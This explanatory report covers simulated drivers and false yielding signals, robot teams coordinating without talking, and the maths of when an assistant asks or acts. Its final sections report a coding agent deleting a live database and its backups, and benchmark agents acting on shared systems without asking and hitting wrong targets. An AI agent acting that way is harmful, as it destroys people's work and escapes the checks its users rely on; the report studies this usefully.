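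The rules fail when the drivers apply them differently. In one run, B stops at 10.8 seconds and judges that A is ahead, then A stops at 11.4 seconds and judges that B is ahead. By then each has fixed its view of who has priority, so both wait. In another run, the car behind brakes so late and so hard that it is in front by the time it has slowed enough to satisfy the stop sign. Both drivers then think they have priority, and A has to brake again. Such disagreements could in principle end in a crash, though Schumann and colleagues saw collisions in only 0.8% of simulations. Rules can cause standoffs outside this model too. *eHMI for All* (2026) uses a virtual crossing without signs or lights, where German law gives priority to the vehicle from the right, and the cars that meet there deadlock.

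Signals take time to resolve the standoffs. In an example without rules, both drivers begin to brake at 3.4 seconds and ask about each other's intention. Neither fully perceives the other's question. B takes the lack of a reply as a sign that A may not yield, which lowers B's uncertainty for a while. The model steadily adds a little noise to this belief, so the uncertainty builds up again, and after 4.6 seconds B asks again. At 5.2 seconds A, now slightly behind, first signals that it will yield, and from 6 seconds it does so continuously. B accelerates and crosses.

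Oddly, signals without rules did better than signals with rules. Stop signs bring both cars almost to a halt, and the drivers can then also disagree about who arrived first. The researchers also strengthened the drivers' preference for keeping up speed, which may favour rules and signals. They did this because some drivers might otherwise have stayed where they were even after the danger had gone. They note that such a change made no significant difference in the single-driver model, but they don't report the effect on deadlocks here.

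### Broken rules and false signals

A driver that fully believes a yielding signal multiplies the weight of futures in which the sender goes first by 0.02, the same factor it uses for a traffic rule. To test misplaced trust, Schumann and colleagues programmed B to drive on at a constant speed while signalling that it would yield, and gave A a lead of up to 10 metres.

In one run, A starts 4 metres ahead. At 4.4 seconds it replans, trusting the signal, and decides it can cross safely by accelerating slightly. B doesn't slow down. The longer B waits, the harder it would have to brake to let A through, and A's model assigns a low probability to very hard braking. The filter can only shift probability between futures that A still considers possible, and B soon yields in hardly any of them. A stops trusting the signal and brakes at 5.8 seconds, when braking can only make the impact less severe.

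Most of the collisions happened when A's lead was between about 3.5 and 5.5 metres. With a longer lead, A got across first, and with a shorter one it lost trust sooner and braked in time. Leads that were almost long enough were the most dangerous, because the false signal made a small acceleration look sufficient. Schumann and colleagues don't report the same test with a car that drives through without signalling, so it is unclear how many of these crashes the signal caused. In the example, though, A's estimate of the collision risk fell to less than a tenth once it believed the signal.

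How honest signals need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The merging driver from the start of this report gets +10 if the other driver yields and −30 if not. Suppose this driver begins at even odds and then sees a yielding signal, which is sent by everyone who will yield and by a fraction f of those who won't. The odds that the sender will yield are then 1 to f. Going is worthwhile only if these odds are better than 3 to 1, so f must be below 1/3. If the payoff for a failed merge is −300 instead, f must be below 1/30. Schumann and colleagues' drivers instead start by assuming that every signal is honest, and change their minds only when the other car's movement contradicts it.

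A broken rule can have the same effect as a false signal. In a follow-up, *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) gave A priority and a lead of 3.25 metres, and put a give-way sign in front of B. In half of the 128 runs, B began to brake after two seconds. In the other half, B kept going, and A started to lose trust after three seconds. A avoided a collision in one run by braking at 5 seconds, but crashed in another when it braked at 5.2 seconds. The paper gives no overall collision rate. One caption also says that B sent a deceptive signal, but the text does not mention one.

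A is slow to react because a driver who will obey the sign and one who won't look alike at first. After three seconds, B could still stop short of the crossing by braking gently, at about 1.5 metres per second squared. After five seconds, it would have to brake at about 3.5. In the paper's other scenario, an oncoming car swerves into A's lane, and A loses trust as soon as the swerve begins.

Similar mistakes contribute to real crashes. *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) cites research that identified one driver's assumption that another would yield as a key factor in fatal crashes at intersections. Waiting for certainty would avoid some of these crashes but bring back the deadlocks. Schumann and colleagues' drivers escape a deadlock by becoming confident enough to go, and they crash when that confidence is misplaced.

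### How people sort it out

The term *space-sharing conflict* in the intersection paper's title comes from Markkula and colleagues, who use it when an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time in the near future. The conflict can look different to each road user. For example, a driver may see an obvious conflict with a pedestrian who is looking at a phone and hasn't noticed the car. The conflict can end when somebody changes course or finds out that there was no conflict after all.

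People seldom use explicit signals to resolve these conflicts. For the interACT project, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021) recorded 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, they report that honking, flashed headlights and hand gestures were all rare. Pedestrians who answered a questionnaire after crossing were more likely to report relying on what the vehicle did than on cues from its driver. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, describe a study by Felbel and colleagues in which only 13% of the cues that drivers reported for lane changes on German motorways were explicit, such as indicators. Movement accounted for 42%, and the surrounding traffic and spacing for 45%.

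Schumann and colleagues argue that their model explains why explicit signals are rare, since movement or rules usually settle who goes first before a signal is needed. Some evidence fits this. Pipkorn and colleagues, whose American study the editorial also covers, found the least two-way communication between moving drivers and pedestrians at zebra crossings and stop signs, where the rules are clearest. Across the studies in the issue, explicit cues also became more common as road users got closer, which would be expected if people signal only when other means have failed. But the model shows only when signals are needed, not when people would send them. Its drivers sometimes ask unnecessarily, including one that asked with a 3-metre lead, got no answer and crossed first anyway.

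The count also depends on what an observer treats as explicit communication. Seeking eye contact is implicit under Markkula and colleagues' definition, because the look also lets the driver see. If people mostly ask with a look, asking could be common even where gestures and flashed headlights are rare.

An explicit signal can also be ambiguous. Markkula and colleagues list flashed headlights both as a way drivers show that they will go first and as a way they let someone else go. In Schumann and colleagues' model, a yielding signal has only one meaning and is equally easy to see from any distance, whereas a wave behind a windscreen can have more than one meaning and is harder to see from farther away.

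The rules are less dependable on real roads too. In another study from the special issue, Zhang and Theisen looked at German intersections where traffic from the right has priority. Cyclists were more likely than drivers to ignore the rule, and all road users gave up their priority more often when they were turning right or arrived later. A driver who gave such a rule as much weight as it has in the model would sometimes be wrong about who would go.

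### Braking that invites someone to cross

Pedestrians often start to cross before a yielding car has stopped, so they must be reading its deceleration as a sign that the driver will let them cross. Drivers often brake harder than they need to and stop short of the crossing, which seems to encourage pedestrians to cross. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road by large-scale integration*, tried to find out what a model needs to reproduce both habits.

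The simplest driver valued each change of speed by looking half a second ahead. A pedestrian with the same short view started to cross early, but the driver never stopped short. Giving the driver a model of the pedestrian's intentions did not change this. The driver stopped short only when it also considered the whole encounter and how its braking would affect the pedestrian's choice.

The driver brakes harder to save time. If the driver and the pedestrian both hold back, the driver waits for nothing. Harder braking makes crossing first more attractive to the pedestrian, who then goes sooner, and the driver can get moving again. The same model also speeds up slightly when it isn't going to yield, as people do. Like the car that had to work out whether a pedestrian would cross, it has no reward for information, but its movements still work as signals because it plans for the pedestrian's response.

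This explains implicit communication better than the intersection model, in which braking informs the other driver only as a side effect. It also has more empirical support. Markkula and colleagues used one controlled experiment to narrow down their models, then correctly predicted outcomes in another. Schumann and colleagues did not compare their two drivers with people, and say suitable data for their scenario are not readily available.

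Schumann and colleagues would like future driver models to infer intentions from movement as well as from signals. They cite Maisto and colleagues' maze as a related approach, but warn of a possible feedback loop. A driver who is confident that the other will yield predicts that the other car will slow down. A carelessly designed model could count that prediction as further evidence of yielding, so the driver would become more and more certain without having observed anything.

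A driverless car's braking is not always a clear signal either. In a driving-simulator study by Mohammad and colleagues, an automated car slowed briefly to show its intention to people deciding whether to overtake. The slowing did not change which gaps they accepted or how fast they responded, perhaps because they couldn't see such small changes in speed in the simulator.

### Displays on driverless cars

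Researchers call the light panels and other displays on the outside of driverless cars *external human–machine interfaces*, or eHMIs. They most often test a signal that the car is yielding, which is also the signal in Schumann and colleagues' model.

The benefits vary with the person and the situation. In an online study by Brill and colleagues, people looked at pictures of automated cars with and without displays. The displays made pedestrians more relaxed and more willing to cross, while cyclists felt safer but were no more willing to cross. People may act differently in front of a moving car than their answers about a picture suggest.

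Lau and colleagues used virtual reality to compare how people responded to three cars: one with no display, one with a fixed display that showed only that it was automated, and one whose display could also show that it was yielding. People started crossing earliest with the third car and trusted it most. But when it did not yield, 3 of the 31 participants crossed unsafely, whereas nobody did so with the other two cars.

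This is the human counterpart of the false signal in the simulation, and it suggests that some people will trust a display over the car's movement. With only 3 cases in 31, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 25%. The finding is also a reason for caution about the early crossings, because people who go because of a display, before the car has visibly slowed, have less time to notice that it isn't stopping.

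The timing of a display also affects how drivers respond. Gwak and colleagues tested displays on platoons of automated trucks merging onto a motorway. When the display appeared at the start of the merge, drivers found the trucks harder to avoid and made more abrupt lane changes. Showing it 300 metres earlier made the trucks easier to avoid without reducing safety. The later display may have surprised drivers when they had little room left to respond.

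The meaning of a display is not always obvious. Lee and colleagues mention earlier work in which people matched signals to messages. Participants rated a pulsing light with a fast sound as the best signal for "I am giving way" and also for "I will start moving". A pedestrian who confused the two could step out just as the car pulled away.

Lee and Domeyer, one of whom works at a Toyota research centre, conclude that it remains unclear whether driverless cars need such displays. The International Organization for Standardization also takes no position on this in its guidance, most recently issued in 2025. It recommends that a display should never contradict the car's motion and should use no more than three messages. It also advises against telling people what to do, because the car can't account for every situation. A car can safely show that it is yielding, but if it tells a pedestrian to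 cross, it may send them in front of a cyclist it hasn't detected.

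## Robot teams that cannot talk

The two simulated drivers could end a standoff by signalling. A team of robots may be unable to do this because radio doesn't reach them, someone is jamming it, or transmitting would reveal their position. If the robots have to divide up several jobs, each must work out the others' destinations from their movements, and move in a way that makes its own destination clear.

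*Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo, 2025) presents a method for this. It combines active inference, the theory behind the leader and follower in the maze, with *epistemic planning*, in which an agent plans using what it thinks others know and believe.

### What one robot thinks another thinks

Suppose robots A and B must go to two goals, one on the left and one on the right, and each goal needs one robot. Robot A can ask itself:

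- Which goal am I heading for? (zero-order)
- Which goal is B heading for? (first-order)
- Which goal does B think I am heading for? (second-order)

Beliefs about beliefs are called *nested*, and they can be nested to any depth. For example, A can have a belief about what B thinks A thinks. Bramblett and colleagues use "third-order" differently, for what A thinks B believes about a third robot. Such a belief is no more deeply nested than a second-order one.

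In their method, each robot estimates how likely every robot on the team, including itself, is to be heading for each goal. It multiplies these probabilities for every combination, drops the combinations that would not complete the mission, and rescales the rest. In an invented example, robots A and B must cover two goals, one on the left and one on the right. A estimates a 70% chance that it is heading right and a 60% chance that B is. The combination with A on the right and B on the left gets 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the reverse gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. After rescaling, these are 61% and 39%, so A goes right. B's measurements are slightly different, and it estimates a 65% chance that it is heading right and a 55% chance that A is. After rescaling, the combination with B on the right and A on the left gets 60%, so B also goes right and neither robot covers the left goal.

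A second-order robot can foresee this, unlike a first-order robot, because it also considers how its path will look to B. If A swings out to the right, B's estimate that A is heading right might rise from 55% to 80%. B is then 68% sure that the right-hand goal is A's, and goes left. A's path is longer but makes its goal clearer, as with the robot arm's curved reach.

But B may reason the same way. The last row of this table shows the case where both robots swing right and A's estimate for B also rises to 80%, while each robot's estimate for itself stays the same.

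| Paths | A concludes | B concludes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both direct | The right-hand goal is mine (61%) | The right-hand goal is mine (60%) | Both go right |
| A swings right, B direct | The right-hand goal is mine (61%) | The right-hand goal is A's (68%) | One goes to each goal |
| Both swing right | The right-hand goal is B's (63%) | The right-hand goal is A's (68%) | Both go left |

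When both robots swing right, each gives way by moving left, and they clash there. Two robots can also misread each other and swap goals, so that each goes to the farther one. Thinking one level deeper doesn't help if both do it, because robots that reason identically from equivalent evidence will reach the same conclusion. Small measurement errors will often make them choose differently, as slightly uneven braking did for the two drivers. An agreed tie-break, such as giving way to the robot with the lower number, would also help and needs no nested beliefs.

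Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2016), in *Better Eager Than Lazy?*, studied mathematically how agents that cannot talk may fail to reach a shared goal. In one example, a chess piece stands in the middle of a row of five squares and has to reach either end. One agent can only move it left and the other only right. Lazy agents, who prefer to leave the work to each other, wait forever. Eager agents, who prefer to act themselves, may move the piece back and forth forever. Eager agents who also minimise the number of remaining moves always succeed if they have the same information, because once the piece has moved to the left, for example, the left end is closer and both agents prefer it.

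The two planners can still fail if one knows only that the left end is a target and the other knows only that the right end is a target. Bolander and colleagues prove that every group of two or more such planners can fail on some solvable task. They suggest that agents could do better by treating each other's moves as signals. If an agent knows its partner is rational and sees it move left, it could infer that there is a target on the left.

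### How the robots choose a path

Bramblett and colleagues' robots know where all the tasks are and what sensors their teammates have. Some robots measure distances and others only angles. Eight robots and 45 tasks allow about 17 trillion assignments, so at each step a robot first narrows the tasks to the most likely one for each teammate and itself. That leaves at most eight tasks, with 40,320 ways to give each robot a different one.

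The robot then gathers evidence about where its teammates are going. A teammate that is close to a task, or pointing towards it, is probably going there. The robot measures this from its own position, then estimates what each teammate would measure. A robot that measures distances can work out what an angle-only teammate sees, but not the other way round. If a robot can't work out a teammate's viewpoint, that viewpoint adds no evidence.

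The robot combines the evidence as in the example and chooses the movement with the lowest expected free energy, which here is

expected entropy of the belief about assignments + expected divergence from the desired outcome

The first term favours movements that should make the robot more certain which robot is going to which task. Swinging out towards a task does this, based on both the robot's own measurements and those it predicts its teammates will make. Like the leader in the maze, the robot informs its teammates while reducing its own uncertainty. The second term is less clear because the published formula compares a belief about assignments with a distribution over positions.

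A robot that drops the unsuitable combinations can never believe that a clash is coming. In the example, A estimated a 42% chance that both robots were heading right, which made this the most likely combination, but A discarded it before deciding.

### Does imagining other viewpoints help?

In simulation, Bramblett and colleagues compared their method with greedy zero-order robots and with first-order robots based partly on Maisto and colleagues' maze model. In one test, two to five robots had to meet at the same goal, which could be any of the two to five available, with 50 random layouts for each combination of team size and number of goals. In another, two to five robots each had to reach a different goal, with 50 layouts for each team size.

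The higher-order robots succeeded more often in both tests. Their success rate fell little as teams grew, while the simpler robots' rate fell steeply. The paper shows these rates only in graphs and reports no computing times. In a third test, teams of two to eight robots worked through 20 to 45 tasks. Higher-order reasoning made little difference to pairs, but it helped teams of four or more finish clearly sooner by reducing duplicated work.

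Whether the robots did better because they took each other's perspective is less certain. Each order of reasoning adds a number between 0 and 1 to the evidence for each goal. With two goals, a robot using zero- and first-order evidence can become up to 88% sure of one teammate's goal in a single update, while a robot using all four orders can become up to 98% sure. Higher-order robots may therefore coordinate better partly because they commit sooner. Scaling up a first-order robot's evidence would test this.

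Bramblett and colleagues also offer a proof that higher-order reasoning reduces the variance of the robots' beliefs, arguing that errors from different viewpoints average out. But a robot calculates every viewpoint from its own measurements, so they all share the same errors. One of the paper's illustrations is also puzzling. An aircraft that measures only angles does better with higher-order reasoning, supposedly because it considers how a ground robot that measures distance sees it, but the paper's own rule doesn't allow it to do that.

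Another useful baseline would be a team that calculates the best assignment once, from every robot's starting position, and sticks to it. The robots know where the tasks are, so this might often be enough.

The researchers also ran the method on small wheeled robots, tracked by motion capture in a space of 4 by 5.5 metres. In one demonstration, three robots met at one of two equally distant points. In another, four robots went to four different goals. The robots took exaggerated paths at first in both. These are single demonstrations, so they don't show how often the method works outside simulation.

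*Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (Reasoner and Bezzo, 2026), by two of the same researchers, uses nested beliefs for a different problem, in which the robots don't know where the task is and the whole team is needed to complete it. A robot that finds the task can wait there or fetch a teammate. It can't tell the teammate anything, so it appears on the opposite side of the teammate from the task. Every robot turns away from a teammate it did not expect to see, so the teammate turns towards the task.

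If a second robot then finds the task, it works out when the first robot probably found it and which teammate the first would have gone to fetch, and avoids fetching the same one. Nested beliefs also help the robots stay predictable. After going round an obstacle, a robot returns to where it thinks its teammates expect it to be, so that they can still find it.

In 600 simulated trials with two to four robots, this method was at least as fast as a first-order baseline in 93.3%. When a robot fetched a teammate, the team saved 169 seconds on average, or 20.8%, although a caption suggests that this average covers only the trials that improved. In one laboratory run, three robots finished in 115 seconds instead of 199, a 42% reduction (the paper reports 57.8%). The baseline robots only predicted where their teammates were and searched elsewhere. A comparison with robots that fetched teammates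 without working out whom the others had fetched would show how much of the saving came from the deeper reasoning.

### Separate beliefs for each partner

Bramblett and colleagues' robots each hold one belief about what the whole team is doing. The agent that Pitliya and colleagues built to swap corners on a grid instead models its partner's beliefs separately. To plan a step, such an agent

1. predicts what its partner will do, given what the partner seems to believe and want;
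2. updates its own view of the world to allow for that action, and considers its own possible actions;
3. predicts what it would then observe;
4. predicts what its partner would observe, and how the partner's beliefs would change;
5. works back through the resulting tree to choose its first action.

It can repeat the first four stages to look further ahead. Pitliya and colleagues call this reasoning "first-order" because it stops at what the partner believes. Bramblett and colleagues, however, would count a belief about what the partner thinks of the agent as second-order.

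The agents do not need to share a goal, but the agent had to know its partner's goal in advance and could see exactly where its partner was. The researchers illustrated each task with individual runs and left statistical tests to future work. They also gave only one agent in each pair a model of its partner. If both had one, each would presumably expect the other to take the centre of the grid, and both would go round it.

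### Partners as part of the hidden state

The *interactive POMDP*, which dates from 2005, is more general. An ordinary POMDP treats other agents as noise in the environment. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) instead adds possible models of the other agent to the hidden state. Each model can include the other agent's beliefs, preferences and abilities, and the first agent uses Bayes' rule to learn which models fit its observations.

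One example is a game with a tiger behind one door and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door earns 10 points, opening the tiger's door loses 100, and listening loses 1 but identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After two growls from the left, an agent is 97% sure where the tiger is, and opening the right-hand door earns an average of 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 6.7 points. But whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger is placed at random again. If the other agent did so between the growls, only the second growl gives information about where the tiger is now, and the average falls to 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. The agent therefore needs to predict when the other will open a door, which depends on what the other has heard. It can also listen for creaks, which are an unreliable sign that the other has opened a door.

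Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi build the models in levels. A level-0 agent treats others as noise, a level-1 agent models others as level 0, and a level-2 agent can model them as level 1. Only a partner at level 1 or above can infer a goal from another robot's movements. A robot therefore has a reason to take a longer path that makes its goal clear only if it is at level 2 or above and its partner's response is likely to make up for the detour. It would then take that path without a separate reward for information.

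The computation required rises quickly with depth. With M models at each level, an agent at level l must solve on the order of Mˡ ordinary POMDPs, so ten models would mean about 10 POMDPs at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. The next table shows how each design scales with team size. It assumes as many tasks as robots for Bramblett and colleagues, nine possible moves per agent for Pitliya and colleagues, and ten models of each partner for the interactive POMDP. The columns contain different kinds of counts, so only their growth can be compared.

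| Team size | Bramblett and colleagues: ways to give each robot its own task | Pitliya and colleagues: joint plans over three steps, before pruning | Interactive POMDP: combinations of partner models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 531,441 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 387 million | 100 |
| 5 | 120 | 206 trillion | 10,000 |

Pitliya and colleagues drop unlikely branches to save time, but they acknowledge that the computation still grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues keep a separate belief about each player, which makes the beliefs much smaller. Ten players who are each one of two types form 1,024 combinations, but an agent can describe them with ten separate beliefs. However, separate beliefs can't represent that one robot will go left only if another goes right, which a team needs to know to divide up tasks.

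Some versions of the interactive POMDP require less computation. In *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013), the computation needed to predict the other agent grows only in proportion to depth, but the prediction step assumes that the environment is fully observable. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) uses random samples instead of exact calculation.

However deeply an agent reasons, it may meet one that reasons more deeply. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi acknowledge that their agents could then fail to predict what the other will do. A level-2 robot that swings out to the right, expecting a level-1 partner to give way, could meet another level-2 robot doing the same. Unlimited depth doesn't solve this, because an agent that modelled its partner perfectly would also have to model the partner's model of it, and this self-reference leads to an impossibility result similar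 to the halting problem.

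## Assistants that choose between asking and acting

A robot that can talk can say where it is going instead of swinging out to one side to show it, and it can ask a teammate what they want. A question is an epistemic action, and a statement made to inform someone else is a social epistemic action. Speaking usually takes less effort than a detour, but it still takes up the listener's time.

The simplest rule for an assistant is to ask when

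chance of guessing wrong × cost of an error > cost of the question

Suppose an error wastes 10 minutes of the user's time and a question takes 1. If an assistant is 80% sure what the user wants, guessing would waste 0.2 × 10 = 2 minutes on average, so it should ask. At 95%, guessing would waste only half a minute on average, so it should act. The two options are equally good at 90%.

This is a special case of the value of information. The rule assumes that the answer will be clear and correct, so the value of a question equals the user's expected loss from a wrong guess. This assistant asks more readily when a mistake would be more serious, unlike the drivers who asked each other at the intersection, who compared effort only with uncertainty.

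The problem is older than language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft assistant from the late 1990s that helped people schedule meetings. LookOut had to decide when to start a conversation with the user and when to act.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats a guess as final, but the user may be able to correct it. If they would spot a wrong result at once and could fix it in 2 minutes, acting at 80% confidence would lose them only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 minutes on average. The assistant should then act and learn from any correction.

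The rule also treats each question separately, but ten questions in an hour probably burden the user more than ten times as much as one, because the user keeps losing their place and may stop reading the questions properly. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. If each prompt took a minute, users would spend about 14 minutes for every action they turned down. Users presumably give some of these approvals out of habit, and those prompts take time without protecting anyone.

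The assistant's confidence can also be wrong. If it puts its chance of being right at 95% but is right only 70% of the time, it expects to lose half a minute on average by guessing but loses 3 minutes.

Such errors matter most when an action cannot be undone. If deleting the wrong files would destroy three eight-hour days of work, or 1,440 minutes, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.93% sure. An assistant probably doesn't know its own reliability that precisely, so it is safer to always ask before such an action than to rely on the calculation. In a 2026 incident that Ji and colleagues describe, a coding agent was reportedly working on a test version of a company's system, which car-rental businesses depended on, when it deleted the live database and its backups.

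### Telling a partner only what they need to know

Sometimes the assistant knows something the person doesn't and has to decide whether to reveal it. *Planning with Partner Uncertainty Modeling for Efficient Information Revealing in Teamwork* (Lo, Short and Thomaz, 2020) describes a planner for a robot in this position. In one example, a robot is fetching sugar for a dessert while its partner is about to look for salt. The robot can take the salt out of the same cupboard and put it where the partner will see it, without explaining the rest of the kitchen.

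The planner uses nested beliefs, as did the robot teams that could not talk. The robot assumes that its partner is unsure of the robot's goal and may wait, ask or explore to find out. For each movement it could make, the robot simulates what the partner would see, how the partner's belief would change and what the partner would do next. It then picks the movement with the best expected result for the pair. A hesitant partner delays both, so the robot reveals its goal when doing so helps the pair overall. The planner needs no separate weight for information, although Lo and colleagues had to weight travel time against factors such as walking side by side at a comfortable pace.

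The test took place in a corridor with two classroom doors on the right. Only the robot knew that it was leading the person to the second door. Knowing the destination early didn't help the person, who should walk straight ahead until the first door in either case. But a simulated follower who expected to go through the first door stopped there and delayed the pair. The robot therefore went straight for about 6 seconds, then moved briefly away from the first door as the pair approached it. A robot using legible motion, which rewards showing the goal early, began a wide curve after 4 seconds and arrived after about 17 seconds, compared with 16 for the first robot.

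Sixteen people walked with both robots and answered 18 questions about each on five-point scales. Lo and colleagues excluded three people's data and one further response because the robot had moved jerkily. The remaining participants rated the new planner as clearer about its intent (p = 0.001), more predictable (p = 0.004), more socially appropriate (p = 0.027) and more natural (3.82 against 2.92, p = 0.028). They also rated it as more fluent to work with (4.00 against 3.33), but this difference was borderline (p = 0.05). Ratings of safety, intelligence and trust did not differ significantly.

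Surprisingly, people found the robot clearer when it showed its goal later. Many followed the legible robot into the middle of the corridor and kept turning to look at it, which suggests that its curve confused them. However, Lo and colleagues chose a corridor where early information was useless, and they tried only one setting of the legible planner. Everyone had also practised with the new planner beforehand, so its straight path may have been familiar. The study collected opinions and did not measure when people worked out which door they were heading for.

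*Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) describes a search-and-rescue robot that reports to a human operator. The robot first plans the best way to do its job and only then chooses what to report, so it never makes a detour to inform anyone. It scores reports by how much they reduce the operator's *weighted entropy*, −Σ wᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, where the weights w are higher for things the operator cares about. A report of a victim can therefore score higher than a report of rubble, even if both provide the same number of bits. In simulation, the robot learned the weights from the scores the operator gave its messages, so it had to send some that the operator didn't value.

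A robot can also inform someone by changing the order of its work. In Shekhar, Favier and Alami (2024), *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions*, a person and a robot sort cubes into two boxes, and the person sometimes leaves to collect cubes from another table. If the robot fills an opaque box while the person is away, the person won't know which box it used. The robot can tell them, wait for them to ask, or hold back one cube and put it in the right box when the person returns.

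A message only helps if the person notices it. Sabu, Renoux and colleagues argue in *First the action has to be perceived for communication to take place* that robots should keep track of whether someone has noticed a message. They describe a robot that finds a faulty part in a noisy workshop and announces it aloud. If the robot wrongly thinks the worker didn't hear, it annoys them by repeating itself, and if it wrongly thinks they did, it may wait forever for them to replace the part. A robot that allowed for the noise could move the part to an agreed place instead. The argument is conceptual and the paper reports no experiment, but it shows that simple calculations of a message's value leave out the chance that the message is missed. A warning that would save 3 minutes if heard saves only 1.5 on average if the worker has a 50% chance of hearing it.

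### One objective for asking, watching and acting

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine work for the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the framework in 2016. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to conversations. In this version, the reward is how well the result matches what the user wanted, minus penalties for making the user read questions, write answers and receive wrong results.

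The machine also needs a model of how the user behaves given what they want. With that model fixed, the game becomes a POMDP in which the user's intent is part of the hidden state. The machine should choose the action with the highest expected reward, whether that is asking, watching or doing the task.

In an example with invented numbers, a user wants either a short or a long report, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance they want the short one. The right version is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0. Asking a question subtracts 1 point and gets a clear answer. Watching what the user does next, much as the kitchen robot learned a goal without words, subtracts 1.5 for the delay and identifies the right version 90% of the time. A correction subtracts 2.

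| What the assistant does | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Writes the short version, with no chance of correction | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Watches first, then writes | 0.9 × 10 − 1.5 = 7.5 |
| Asks first, then writes | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Writes the short version, and the user corrects it if necessary | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 |

The assistant should act if the user can correct it, and ask if the user can't. If a correction reduced the payoff by 5, acting would be worth 8.5, less than asking. Like the car at the pedestrian crossing, the assistant needs no separate reward for gaining information.

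The calculation depends on the assistant's model of the user. Suppose the assistant expects the user to correct every wrong version, but the user notices only a third of them. Acting is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × ⅓ × 8 = 7.8, and the assistant should have asked. If the user says nothing, the assistant also concludes that they certainly wanted the short version, but Bayes' rule with the user's real habits gives a probability of only 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × ⅔) = 78%. An assistant that treats silence as approval can become certain of something false and stop asking about it.

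The assistant's list of possible intents can also be wrong. If the user wants slides but the assistant considers only a short report and a long one, Bayes' rule can only shift probability between those two. More evidence may then make the assistant more confident in a report the user doesn't want. This can happen even when the assistant shares the user's reward, because it pursues its own estimate of that reward.

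### An assistant that works out whether to ask

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues turned the framework into a method called REVOIR. A language model suggests possible intents and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to several possible questions and estimates how good its next action would be after each answer. The assistant asks the best question only if its value, minus a penalty for asking, is higher than the value of acting immediately. The method looks only one step ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only together with a later one.

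The tests of REVOIR covered ambiguous factual questions and household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences. In the household tasks, using the older model Llama 3.1 70B, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences when it had examples of other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44%, although it asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than an assistant that always asked, so its advantage must come partly from what it asked or how it used the answers.

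On the factual questions, a version that aimed for information gain instead of better results was about as accurate but asked more questions. When users could correct answers afterwards, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total. An ordinary assistant based on GPT-5.4 mini asked very few questions when its reasoning effort was set above low. It apparently used the extra reasoning to improve its answer instead of considering whether it had understood the question.

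Language models or the benchmark's own program simulated the users in these tests. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave the assistant a different model of the user from the one that produced the replies, and they report that REVOIR also handled an inattentive simulated user. Real people may be wrong in less predictable ways, and the researchers call testing with real people an important next step.

### When language models ask

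Most assistants have no such calculation built in, and they often fail to ask even when they can recognise an unclear request. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that language models often identified a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered it when simply given the question. Giving them relevant documents made them even less likely to ask.

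Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, found a similar gap for permission. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, such as a request to clean up generated files. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether an assistant should carry out a proposed action, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. They then did 48 of the tasks themselves with simulated tools. Every model asked less often when acting than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%.

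Several things changed between the two tests, so the cause is unclear. In the test where they had to act, for example, the models had to come up with the action themselves, and the instructions didn't mention permission. The models do seem able to follow a clear rule. When a written policy settled whether to ask, the three models Pochampally tested were right at least 97% of the time.

Even in the judging test, models differed in how much they responded to risk. They chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action could not be undone, and 0 to 65 points less often when the stakes were higher. These figures are rough because about half of the scenario pairs for these two features also differed in some other way.

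Coding agents responded much less to risk when they were doing the work. Ji and colleagues gave agents 69 operations tasks, such as deleting old branches of a project, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction that varied in how clearly they stated the action, the target and the possible damage. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would affect a shared or live system. They asked more often when the target was unclear, but many still guessed. When agents acted on instructions with the vaguest targets, they affected the wrong thing in 75% of runs, compared with 10% when the instruction named the target exactly.

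| Agent program and model | Asked the user | Did only what the user intended | Wrong target or too broad an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

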